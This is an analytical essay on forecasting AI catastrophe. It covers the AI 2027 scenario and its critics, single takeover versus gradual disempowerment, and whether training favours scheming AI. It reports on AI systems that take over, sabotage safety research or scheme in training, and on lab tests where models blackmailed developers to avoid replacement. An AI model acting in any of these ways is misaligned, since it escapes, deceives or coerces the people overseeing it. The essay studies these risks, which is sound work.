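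The authors called AI 2027 their best guess, but they didn't expect events to move that fast. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with so much detail. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means he saw roughly an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

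Kokotajlo and his co-authors think detail is worth including even though it makes a scenario less likely. They compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are valuable even though no real war would follow the script. Writing out the full sequence of events made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Definite predictions also let people check years later who was right. Kokotajlo had some success with an earlier, shorter scenario, written in August 2021, whose predictions included $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports.

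Lifland gave AXRP an example of what the team learned by writing AI 2027. They tried to write a happy ending in which humanity would survive even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but every version they considered required an unrealistic amount of cooperation between governments. In the happy ending they published, a pause of a few months is enough, though the characters can't be sure of that. The team's failure is only weak evidence that no realistic path exists, since other writers might have found one. But someone who only says "we should slow down" doesn't have to work out how long a pause could last, so may never notice the difficulty.

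A detailed scenario is also harder to update than a single-number forecast. Lifland said that moving the story's main events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work, so the team made few such changes as its forecasts developed. Kokotajlo's own median moved later between the first draft and publication, but the date in the story did not change.

### Why the most likely path is too smooth

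In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms agrees with much of *AI 2027* but objects that people confuse its most likely date with its median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 18% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 82% chance that the event will come later. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total passes 50%.

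Harms also thinks AI 2027's method invites the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go more smoothly than such projects usually do. Each step in the plan is the most likely next one, but something usually goes wrong along the way. For AI, that could be a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack, drastic new laws or a scandal involving a chief executive. Some surprises would speed up AI progress, but Harms thinks they couldn't speed it up as much as others could slow it down.

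Lifland recognises the problem. An author who always picks the most likely next step will never include a very strange event if the chance of one is 3% each month. Over thirty months, the chance of no such event is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. With four independent kinds of strange event, each with the same monthly chance, it is 0.97¹²⁰, or under 3%. The uneventful story is then very untypical, but it is still the most probable single story, about 32 times as probable as any version with one particular surprise in one particular month (0.97 / 0.03).

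An author could give a scenario a more realistic number of surprises by adding a few at random, though the particular ones would almost certainly be wrong. Lifland thinks the *AI 2027* team perhaps should have done more of this, but he also expected critics to attack anything that looked absurd. Harms predicted that people would eventually say *AI 2027* was too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

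### Assumptions that detail exposes

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts for the sake of argument that AI will advance about as fast as the scenario describes. He objects that only one side seems to benefit. In the scenario, the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

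Buterin concentrates on the scenario's biological attack, which kills almost everyone in 2030. Better ventilation and air filters might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would now infect about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. A world with the technology in the story could presumably do better. Buterin doesn't claim that people would win such a war, but he thinks a good chance that the attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI from starting one.

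Buterin says these defences work only if the AI doesn't already control them, can't hack every country's systems, and can't persuade people that they need no protection. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, misaligned systems already run both the American and the Chinese governments in practice, so the first condition fails long before the attack. His objection is therefore stronger against the biological weapon than against the takeover that precedes it. But it does show that the takeover depends on other people's AI systems being unable or unwilling to help them, which the short statement "AI takes control from humans" leaves out.

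A critic who writes as titotal examined the forecasting model published alongside the story. It used the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of the software tasks they can usually complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In one version of the model, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Adding up all the doublings, however many there are, gives:

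4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether AI systems start with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 billionths of a second. The starting ability that researchers had measured has no effect on that date. Titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable quantities, to the same eleven measurements. Both fitted well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Neither the data nor the number of adjustable quantities gave a reason to prefer one curve over the other.

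Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which led the team to adjust the model, but had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. Lifland had not fully trusted the model himself. Its median date for a superhuman programmer was December 2028, and he had chosen 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. The criticism weakens the case for the story's dates much more than for its events, because the team didn't derive the story from the model.

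### How its dated claims have fared

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions, first in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table combines some of those results with results from its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August 2026.

| What happens in *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
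| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index, probably more in reality |
| Leading company can keep out top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Not achieved |

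In February 2026, the authors estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in the story. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising this to about 75%, and the August update gives a range of 70% to 90%. At 75% speed, an event the story places twelve months after publication would happen after sixteen months. Harms was right that the story would be too fast, though the delay has been modest so far.

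These percentages depend on how the authors calculate them. In February, they got about 58% to 66% by averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for time horizons was 104% when they compared it with a typical run of their model, but 66% when they compared it with the curve on a graph they had published, which contained an error. The authors disclosed all this, but they were still grading their own predictions. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* lists the evidence for and against each prediction, so readers can check the grades.

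Revenue has continued to keep pace with the story in 2026. In the story, the leading company reaches a yearly rate of $55 billion during the year. Todd's combined July figure for OpenAI and Anthropic means that the larger had at least $50 billion. The authors consider their forecast of how much the public would worry about AI their biggest error, though they wonder whether they chose a poor survey to measure it.

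The forecasts behind AI 2027 have moved both later and earlier since it was published. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2028 when the story came out and later moved to about 2030. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

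Kokotajlo now uses the story itself as a forecasting method. He writes down a detailed path, later checks whether events are roughly following it, and if they are, adjusts the remaining dates to the observed speed. If events move at 75% of the story's pace, programming would be automated in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This is a sensible way to correct a timetable when events are late, but it doesn't help with events that may never happen, such as China's national project.

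### What a hit or a miss says about the rest

*AI 2027* makes hundreds of claims, and nobody expected all of them to come true. At least one has already failed, which makes the scenario false if taken literally, but the important question is how much each result should change our confidence in the remaining claims.

That depends on whether the claims share a cause. Suppose we think it equally likely that AI progress is fast or slow, and use these invented probabilities:

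| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue prediction comes true | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Benchmark prediction comes true | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| AI automates programming by 2028 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Capable systems turn out to be misaligned | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At the start, the probability that AI automates programming by 2028 is 0.35. If the revenue prediction comes true, the probability of fast progress rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, and the probability of automation rises to 0.43. If we learn only that the benchmark prediction has failed, the probability of fast progress falls to 0.3 and the probability of automation falls to 0.25. In both cases the probability of misalignment stays at 0.3, because in this example it doesn't depend on speed. A company's revenue can be evidence about when powerful AI will arrive without being evidence about what goals that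 AI will have.

A correct prediction provides no evidence for a scenario if every competing view predicted the same thing. AI 2027, for example, describes how companies write down rules for a model and train it to follow them. Its authors point out that this passage was correct but provides no evidence, because it was already true when they published it.

In AI 2027, the leading American company keeps racing despite signs that its AI is misaligned, because China has stolen its model and is only a few months behind. If China has not started the national project that the scenario predicted, that pressure may be weaker. But the real American companies are much closer to one another than the scenario's leader is to its American rivals, which could produce the same pressure without China. Together, these two errors may leave the probability of a reckless race about the same.

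Nearly all the results so far concern 2025 and 2026, which AI 2027 forecasts largely by extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The scenario departs from those trends in 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically and the systems start working against their developers. A good record up to December 2026 is evidence that AI 2027 extends the right trends, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI system would sabotage safety research or how a committee would vote after discovering the sabotage.

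## Does simplicity favour one AI takeover over many smaller causes?

Many people who doubt the details of *AI 2027* still expect its ending, and they often defend this as the simplest view. In this view, AI becomes more capable than people, has different goals, and takes over. Others expect many smaller harms to add up without any decisive event. Whether the simpler view is also more probable depends on what each side has to assume.

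### The case for one takeover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome of a conflict with superintelligent AI is easier to predict than the path to it. They compare this to playing against the best chess program, where a person can predict that they will lose but not which moves the program will make. The book tells a detailed story about an AI called Sable, but only as one way things could go.

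This is sound up to a point, because a class of paths is at least as probable as any path inside it. But we can predict the result of the chess game because we already know that the program plays far better than people and is trying to win. People disagree about whether AI will be much more capable than humanity and have goals that conflict with ours, so the endpoint is easy to predict only for someone who already accepts both.

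The book's main claim is also conditional: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. If smaller AI harms caused society to collapse before anyone built one, the claim could still be true.

Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, tries to make the argument as simple as possible:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will become better than people at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks.
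2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world.
3. Developers can't specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do.
4. "This can all end very badly."

The fourth step is the conclusion, and the word "can" makes it modest. Linch later makes the stronger claim that people who share the world with far more capable beings that want different things will by default not get what they want. To support that claim, we need to know how different the AI systems' goals would be and whether anything would stop the systems from acting on them.

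Linch's argument also concerns many AI systems rather than one. One way Linch thinks people might die is as bystanders in a war between several of them. So the argument supports AI takeover in general, but not Breakout in particular.

Linch (2026) wrote on the EA Forum that earlier introductions tended to overcomplicate things, but that some extraneous details had got into the new one too. In a comment on the LessWrong version, *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, Linch also admitted to deliberately dropping many signs of uncertainty to make the article more pleasant to read. That is reasonable in a popular essay, but readers then can't tell how sure the author is of each step. *The Basic Case For Doom* offers another argument with "just a few steps", none of them obviously wrong. Even so, four steps that each have a 70% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, have only a 24% chance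 of all being true.

### The case for many causes

The idea that people could lose control without a decisive battle owes much to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He describes two kinds of failure without asking readers to choose between them. In the first, people use AI to pursue what they can measure, such as lower reported crime rather than less crime, and AI becomes so good at this that human judgement can no longer steer society. In the second, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves, and many of them fail people at the same time, perhaps during a war or some other crisis.

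Kulveit and colleagues develop something close to the first half in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that as institutions stop depending on people, the changes could reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers might use their money to weaken the laws that protect workers.

The accumulative scenario in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* ends more abruptly. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and hackers can get into people's refrigerators. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

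Kasirzadeh sees three ways a catastrophe with many smaller causes differs from a takeover by one superintelligence: its harm starts with many systems, spreads through particular parts of society instead of everywhere at once, and builds up gradually.

The table lists the main premises of each argument, along with some that its authors leave unstated or open.

| Argument | Stated | Unstated or open |
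| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Present methods would give a superintelligence goals nobody chose; it could defeat humanity | Someone builds it; nothing else decides the future first |
| Linch | AI surpasses people; it pursues goals; developers can't specify or verify them | The goals conflict badly enough with ours; other AI systems don't protect us |
| Kasirzadeh | AI causes many smaller harms; they reinforce one another; a shock then causes collapse | How many harms are enough; society doesn't repair the damage in time; survivors never rebuild |
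| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions serve people partly because they need them; AI removes the need; the changes reinforce one another | People don't act while they still can; no AI seizes control first |

Someone else could divide these premises differently, but neither side clearly assumes less. All four arguments also require that people fail to prevent the outcome.

### More assumptions or only more parts?

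Kasirzadeh's scenario looks complicated because it contains five kinds of harm, from manipulation to the infringement of rights. Whether that makes it less probable depends on how many of them must become severe to cause a collapse. Suppose each has a 40% chance of becoming severe, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that enough of them do, and how adding a sixth changes that chance.

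| | Five kinds of harm | Six kinds of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapse requires all of them | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Collapse requires any three | 32% | 46% |

Adding a sixth harm to the list makes a collapse less probable if the collapse requires all six, because the sixth is an extra assumption. But if any three are enough, the sixth makes a collapse more probable, because it adds more ways for three to occur.

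Kasirzadeh doesn't say how many harms it would take, and she leaves it to other work to find the thresholds. She calls her scenario a "perfect storm", which usually means a rare combination of circumstances, and the scenario as written is improbable. But her general hypothesis is only that disruptions weaken society until some event brings it down, which could happen with a different set of harms and without the cyberattack.

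A critic could make a single takeover look complicated in the same way, by listing the computers, money, factories and power stations that a superintelligence would need to control. The list counts against the takeover only if at least one item on it is essential.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because society is complex and the model shows what to monitor. In her view, the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips is simple and elegant but ignores how AI would interact with the rest of the world.

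This is a good reason to study how harms combine, but it doesn't show that they are likely to end in catastrophe. A realistic model of a complex society might show that the society usually recovers. The objection doesn't show that a collapse is unlikely either, since an event can be probable even if nobody can predict how it will happen.

### What the short argument leaves out

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the usual argument to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. She then raises sixteen objections and describes what the world might look like if each one mattered.

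Several of them concern what it means to pursue a goal. An AI might work to make Walmart profitable as an employee would, without trying to take over the universe to do it. Its goals might also be close enough to ours to avoid a catastrophe. Some people worry that AI will learn human values but miss something essential, such as our dislike of boredom. Grace answers that AI systems trained on pictures of faces don't usually omit essential features such as the nose.

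Grace also doubts that being cleverer than any one person would be enough to take control, because people get most of their power from society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and having John von Neumann on the project "did not reduce it to an afternoon". Even an AI that could take over might have easier ways to achieve its goals. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

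Multiplying the probabilities that each of the sixteen objections fails would be a mistake, because some objections overlap and others, if correct, would imply a different kind of catastrophe rather than none. Grace's version of the third claim, for example, allows AI to gain control rapidly or gradually, so an objection to rapid takeover does not rule out gradual takeover.

Her last objection is that the argument seems to prove too much. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual, yet we don't usually think they will end humanity. She suggests one possible answer, that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them to some extent. But Kulveit and colleagues are worried because AI could change that. A corporation that needs no human workers has lost one of the things that kept it in check. This defence of the argument for takeover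 therefore relies on the main premise of the argument for gradual disempowerment.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that most of the gaps either have answers elsewhere or disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. They assume only that people will want AI to achieve very difficult things, such as preventing all diseases, and not that AI will relentlessly maximise anything. A system that could reliably achieve such things would have to find methods no human has thought of, and many possible methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. They add that the first superhuman AI doesn't have to be able to defeat humanity, because people will keep building more capable systems until one can.

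This version drops some doubtful assumptions, but it requires people to keep going until their systems are dangerous and their safety methods no longer work. A reader objected that people would get better at controlling AI with experience, and might use some AI systems to keep others in check. One of the two authors agreed that the reply hadn't addressed this well. For a compact argument, that author would probably rely on something like the first half of Christiano's essay, in which AI systems work within society and people own the economy on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they want. So this defender of the basic argument thought the slow version was more robust.

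Some of Grace's doubts have also become weaker since 2022. She imagined a world where people mostly wanted AI that transforms inputs, such as turning a description into a picture, and where AI that acts on its own remained a small part of the economy. Linch points out that Anthropic's models now carry out coding projects autonomously. This makes it more believable that AI will pursue goals, but it is much weaker evidence that AI would find a takeover worthwhile.

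Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar complaint about the short argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In his view, people who think training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power mistake a vague argument about incentives, "one that masks many hidden assumptions", for definitive proof. He thinks one of the most important of these assumptions is that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated than that and pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

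Amodei still takes the danger seriously, but he thinks the argument for it doesn't depend on "a specific narrow story". An AI might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. Each of these may be improbable, but a catastrophe would require only one of them, or another that nobody has thought of. His version takes longer to explain than "AI will seek power", but it assumes less because it doesn't depend on any one cause.

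In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's description of the pessimists a straw man. He argues that power is useful for almost any goal or set of goals, and that an AI guided by rules or virtues could also decide to acquire more of it. A commenter on the post quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, and that an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous. The commenter adds that it is unfair to call single-minded behaviour a hidden assumption, because it is a conclusion people have carefully argued for.

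Yudkowsky's reply deals well with the number of goals. But it describes a superintelligence that already does whatever best achieves its goals, while Amodei and Grace doubt that AI systems will be so consistent. (Whether training tends to produce such systems is a separate question.)

### One disease or several?

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient has several symptoms. The principle of diagnostic parsimony is that they should look for one disease that explains everything. The opposing principle, Hickam's dictum, is that "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases" (quoted in Aberegg, Poole and Locke, 2024, *Hickam’s Dictum*). *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes a patient whose chest pain, trouble breathing and vomiting of blood suggested a torn oesophagus. The patient turned out to have a collapsed lung, an inflamed pancreas and bleeding in the upper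 gut.

Which principle is more likely to give the right diagnosis depends on the patient. *Diagnostic Parsimony* (Autzen, 2022) illustrates this with someone who seems to have pneumonia but is also coughing up blood. Pneumonia occasionally causes this, but a tumour in the airway can too. A doctor who diagnoses only pneumonia is denying that there is a tumour. This is an use of the razor of denial, so the simpler diagnosis isn't automatically more probable.

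Suppose that 5% of patients with pneumonia alone cough up blood, compared with 40% of those who also have a tumour. If one in 10,000 young pneumonia patients has a tumour, a young patient who coughs up blood has about a 0.08% chance of having one. If one in 20 elderly smokers with pneumonia has a tumour, the chance for an elderly smoker who coughs up blood is about 30%. Pneumonia alone is still more likely for the smoker, but most doctors would take a 30% chance of a tumour seriously.

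How common the diseases are also matters. When each explanation fits the symptoms equally well, two common diseases can be more probable than one rare disease, but two independent rare diseases almost never are. For example, if two common diseases each affect one person in 20, independently, then having both is about 28 times as probable as having only a rare disease that affects one person in 10,000. If all three diseases were that rare, the single disease would be about 10,000 times as probable as the pair.

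Diseases aren't always independent, though. Autzen mentions that patients with weakened immune systems, such as people with HIV, can have bacterial pneumonia and tuberculosis together. Multiplying the ordinary rates of the two infections would greatly underestimate the chance that such a patient has both. The patient has one problem if we count only the underlying cause, or three if we also count the infections it leads to.

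Published cases mostly support looking for a connection. According to The Hospitalist, researchers examined 220 case records and problem-solving reports and found that the final diagnosis was a unifying one in all of them. Newswise reports that when patients had several diagnoses, usually one disease had caused another, the patient already had one of them, or one had no symptoms and doctors found it by chance. Independent diseases that each caused symptoms were rare. Medical journals may be more likely to publish puzzles with a neat answer, so the 220 cases probably make unifying diagnoses look more common than they are. In family medicine, *Comorbidity in primary care* concludes that most observed associations between health problems aren't causal. Both findings could be right, because explaining one puzzling illness is different from explaining everything on a patient's record.

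A single diagnosis is attractive when it accounts for several symptoms that would otherwise be a coincidence. Much of this argument doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe, which hasn't produced any symptoms to explain and may never happen. Assessing the risk is more like advising a healthy forty-year-old who asks what might go wrong in the next thirty years. Rather than choose the simplest disease and rule out the others, a doctor might give separate risks for heart disease and cancer and point out that smoking raises both.

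As in medicine, the answer still depends on how common each problem is and whether the problems share a cause. Nobody knows how common AI takeovers or gradual disempowerment are among societies that build advanced AI. We know a little more about shared causes. Competition between companies could leave society open to several kinds of catastrophe at once, much as a weakened immune system leaves a patient open to several infections.

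Evidence for one cause also affects the probability of other causes differently when the outcome hasn't happened yet. Once a doctor finds that pneumonia is causing a patient's cough, a second lung disease becomes less probable, because the cough is already explained. Linch mentions laboratory tests in which AI models blackmailed developers to avoid being replaced. Such results make a takeover more probable, but they don't make gradual disempowerment less probable in the same way, because there is no collapse yet for either to explain.

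### The scenarios are not exclusive

Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk according to whether humanity first goes through a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If E is an existential outcome and C is such a catastrophe, the total risk is:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

The second part includes cases in which people gradually and permanently lose their influence without any acute disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that omitting this part requires explicitly assuming that its probability is zero.

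Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and a 30% chance that such a catastrophe leads to an existential outcome. Together these give a 6% risk. If no catastrophe happens, suppose there is still a 5% chance of an existential outcome. That adds 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, for a total of 10%. Someone who considers only a violent takeover, because it is the simplest story, would miss at least two fifths of the risk. To justify leaving out the 4%, they would have to show that people can't permanently lose control without a catastrophe, which is a large extra assumption that makes their view less simple.

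This division is different from the one between a single takeover and many smaller causes:

| | With an acute catastrophe | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI seizes control | AI kills almost everyone, as in *AI 2027* | AI quietly takes over the main institutions and leaves people alive |
| Many smaller causes | Kasirzadeh's blackouts and wars | Gradual disempowerment |

A takeover might kill no one, so even someone certain that the danger comes from a takeover should include the second part of the formula.

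The two kinds of scenario can also be stages of the same history. Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence on AI may leave people with fewer ways to intervene, and that a catastrophe may speed up their loss of influence. For example, companies and armies might hand more and more decisions to AI for ten years, as in Drift, until one system uses its position to seize control, as in Breakout. Predictions of a takeover and warnings about growing dependence would then both have been correct.

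A forecaster who treats takeover and gradual disempowerment as rivals may therefore update in the wrong direction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society comes to depend heavily on AI, and that the chance of a takeover is 30% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a takeover is then 20%. If the forecaster learns that society has become heavily dependent and counts this as evidence for gradual disempowerment, they might lower their estimate of a takeover, when they should raise it to 30%.

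## Does it matter that AI training may itself favour simple goals?

In Breakout, an AI system acquires a goal its developers did not intend. Whether that happens depends on how they train it, and training seems to favour simple solutions. If it also favours simple goals, then a simpler goal is more likely, even if the scenario involving it takes longer to describe. An AI that only wants to accumulate hydrogen has a simple goal, for example, even though explaining how it achieves that goal might take many pages. Training is a physical process, so researchers can at least partly test whether it favours simple goals.

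### Why networks tend to find simple functions

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a picture into an output such as the word "cat". Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples. The network's function is the complete table of inputs and the outputs it gives for them. Many functions match the training examples equally well but can differ on other inputs. A training process tends to find some of these functions rather than others, and this tendency is called its inductive bias.

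A bias towards simplicity can arise because many parameter settings produce the same function. Imagine a network with ten on-off switches. If a simple function needs only three switches in particular positions, the other seven can be in any position, so 128 of the 1,024 possible settings produce it. If a more complex function needs eight switches in particular positions, only 4 settings produce it. Setting the switches at random would therefore produce the simple function 32 times as often. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed that real networks work in a similar way.

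Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations. They trained networks on 64 of these combinations and tested the networks on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than guessing on the other half. The networks did far better than guessing when the true function was simple.

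The researchers then weakened the bias by drawing the networks' starting parameters from a wider range, which made them worse at learning simple functions. These networks still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the probability of an average function, but that was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The pattern was similar for handwritten digits and small photographs, though those systems were too big for the full calculation.

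In the normal networks, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability but also doubled the number of functions. The 2025 journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, states in its abstract that these two effects cancel exactly. So before training, each simple function is more probable than each complex one, but simple functions as a group are no more probable than complex ones, much as in Huemer's numerousness account. Training leads the network to a simple function if one fits the data. There may be no simple function that fits a vast record of human behaviour, so an AI that learns from such a record may not end up with anything simple.

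These were small networks that learned to classify things, and none of the functions they learned was a goal. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity. The strength of the simplicity bias also depends on the network's design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had such an extreme simplicity bias that they failed to learn from some noisy data.

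The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network will switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex rule once the better fit makes up for the extra complexity. Suppose a network can recognise cows by the green background, a rule that takes 20 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits of error per picture. Recognising their shape takes 200 bits and leaves 0.1 bits of error per picture. Counting both the rule and its errors, the shape rule takes fewer bits in total once there are more than 900 pictures. If goals work in the same way, more training could replace a crude goal with the intended one, but only if the two lead to different behaviour in training.

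### Counting the goals of a schemer

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a case in which they don't. A "schemer" is an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. It has to understand that developers are training it, care about what happens after the training task ends, and expect good performance to help it gain that power.

If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a model that does well without scheming has to want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, and collect coins so that nobody changes its goals. Many more goals therefore lead to good performance through scheming than without it. According to the "strict counting argument", this means training will probably produce a schemer.

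Carlsmith doesn't find this convincing. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that doesn't show where Bob had dinner, because he may prefer Mexican food. Training might similarly prefer models that don't scheme. It can also select very strongly. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, a hundred training steps that each halved the possibilities would offset this, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

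He gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids them. He admits that this isn't very principled. His overall estimate, which he calls a gut feeling, is about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has learned long real-world tasks by the standard methods of 2023.

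Carlsmith is torn about how likely scheming is. Goals that lead to scheming seem very common among possible goals, but "this model does well because it wants power later" seems a rather specific explanation that requires several things to be true. Scheming looks likely if we count goals and unlikely if we count the claims in the explanation, but neither count measures how often training would produce it.

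### How much simpler could a schemer's goal be?

A separate argument is that schemers can have simpler goals, because a wider range of goals is compatible with scheming. If training favours simplicity, it might favour schemers. Carlsmith agrees that schemers may have some advantage but thinks it is tiny.

He imagines a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, so a schemer that didn't need the concept of honesty would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer does need it, because it has to know what its developers want to see, so it can save parameters only on specifying which concept is its goal. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, that takes only 50 bits, or a twenty-billionth of the model at one parameter per bit.

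Scheming also requires extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that it should play along, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. If a model can take 10,000 steps in a row for each input, using ten of them to decide to play along takes 0.1% of its computation. As a share of the model's resources, this is a thousand times the larger of the two savings. Parameters and computing steps aren't directly comparable, but Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He also thinks that both could be too small to matter.

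The simplicity argument also has an odd implication. If training selected strongly for the simplest goal, a model that had only ever collected coins might end up pursuing hydrogen, just because that was the simplest goal for it. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. Someone could reply that whatever is prominent in training becomes simpler for the model, but that would also make the intended goal and the reward simpler, since both are very prominent in training. Carlsmith gives the simplicity argument little weight beyond what he already gives the hazy counting argument.

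### The comparison with overfitting

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Far more functions fit the training examples but fail on new ones than fit both, so by a counting argument, networks should overfit. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Almost every function that gets those 992 right fails on the rest, yet networks learn to do new sums correctly.

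Networks can also learn the bad solutions. When researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data, the networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but close to chance on others. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5% on new examples.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, would make everything 50% likely. They also doubt that an AI will have a separate component for its goal, which training could fill with any goal at all. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and training shapes the behaviour. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That is 250 times lower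 than Carlsmith's figure, though his assumes a model that already has goals and understands its situation.

A commenter on the essay defends counting parameter settings or programs instead of functions. In the switch example, counting functions treats the two functions as equally likely, while counting settings correctly favours the simpler one by 32 to 1. Counting settings also predicts that networks will learn real patterns when those patterns are simple, so the success of deep learning doesn't refute this method. But the counting argument for scheming then needs an estimate of how many settings produce schemers, which a long list of goals such as paperclips and staples doesn't provide.

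The commenter thinks we can still say something about that number. A description that leaves an AI's goal open is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, just as a function that leaves more switches free is simpler. Whatever filled the gap would then be the goal, and the AI would scheme to achieve it. This assumes that the AI has such a gap, which Belrose and Pope deny, and that it is good at planning and deception. The commenter replies that anyone discussing very powerful AI has already assumed those abilities. That seems right, but an AI that can deceive may seldom do so, as is true of many people who can lie well.

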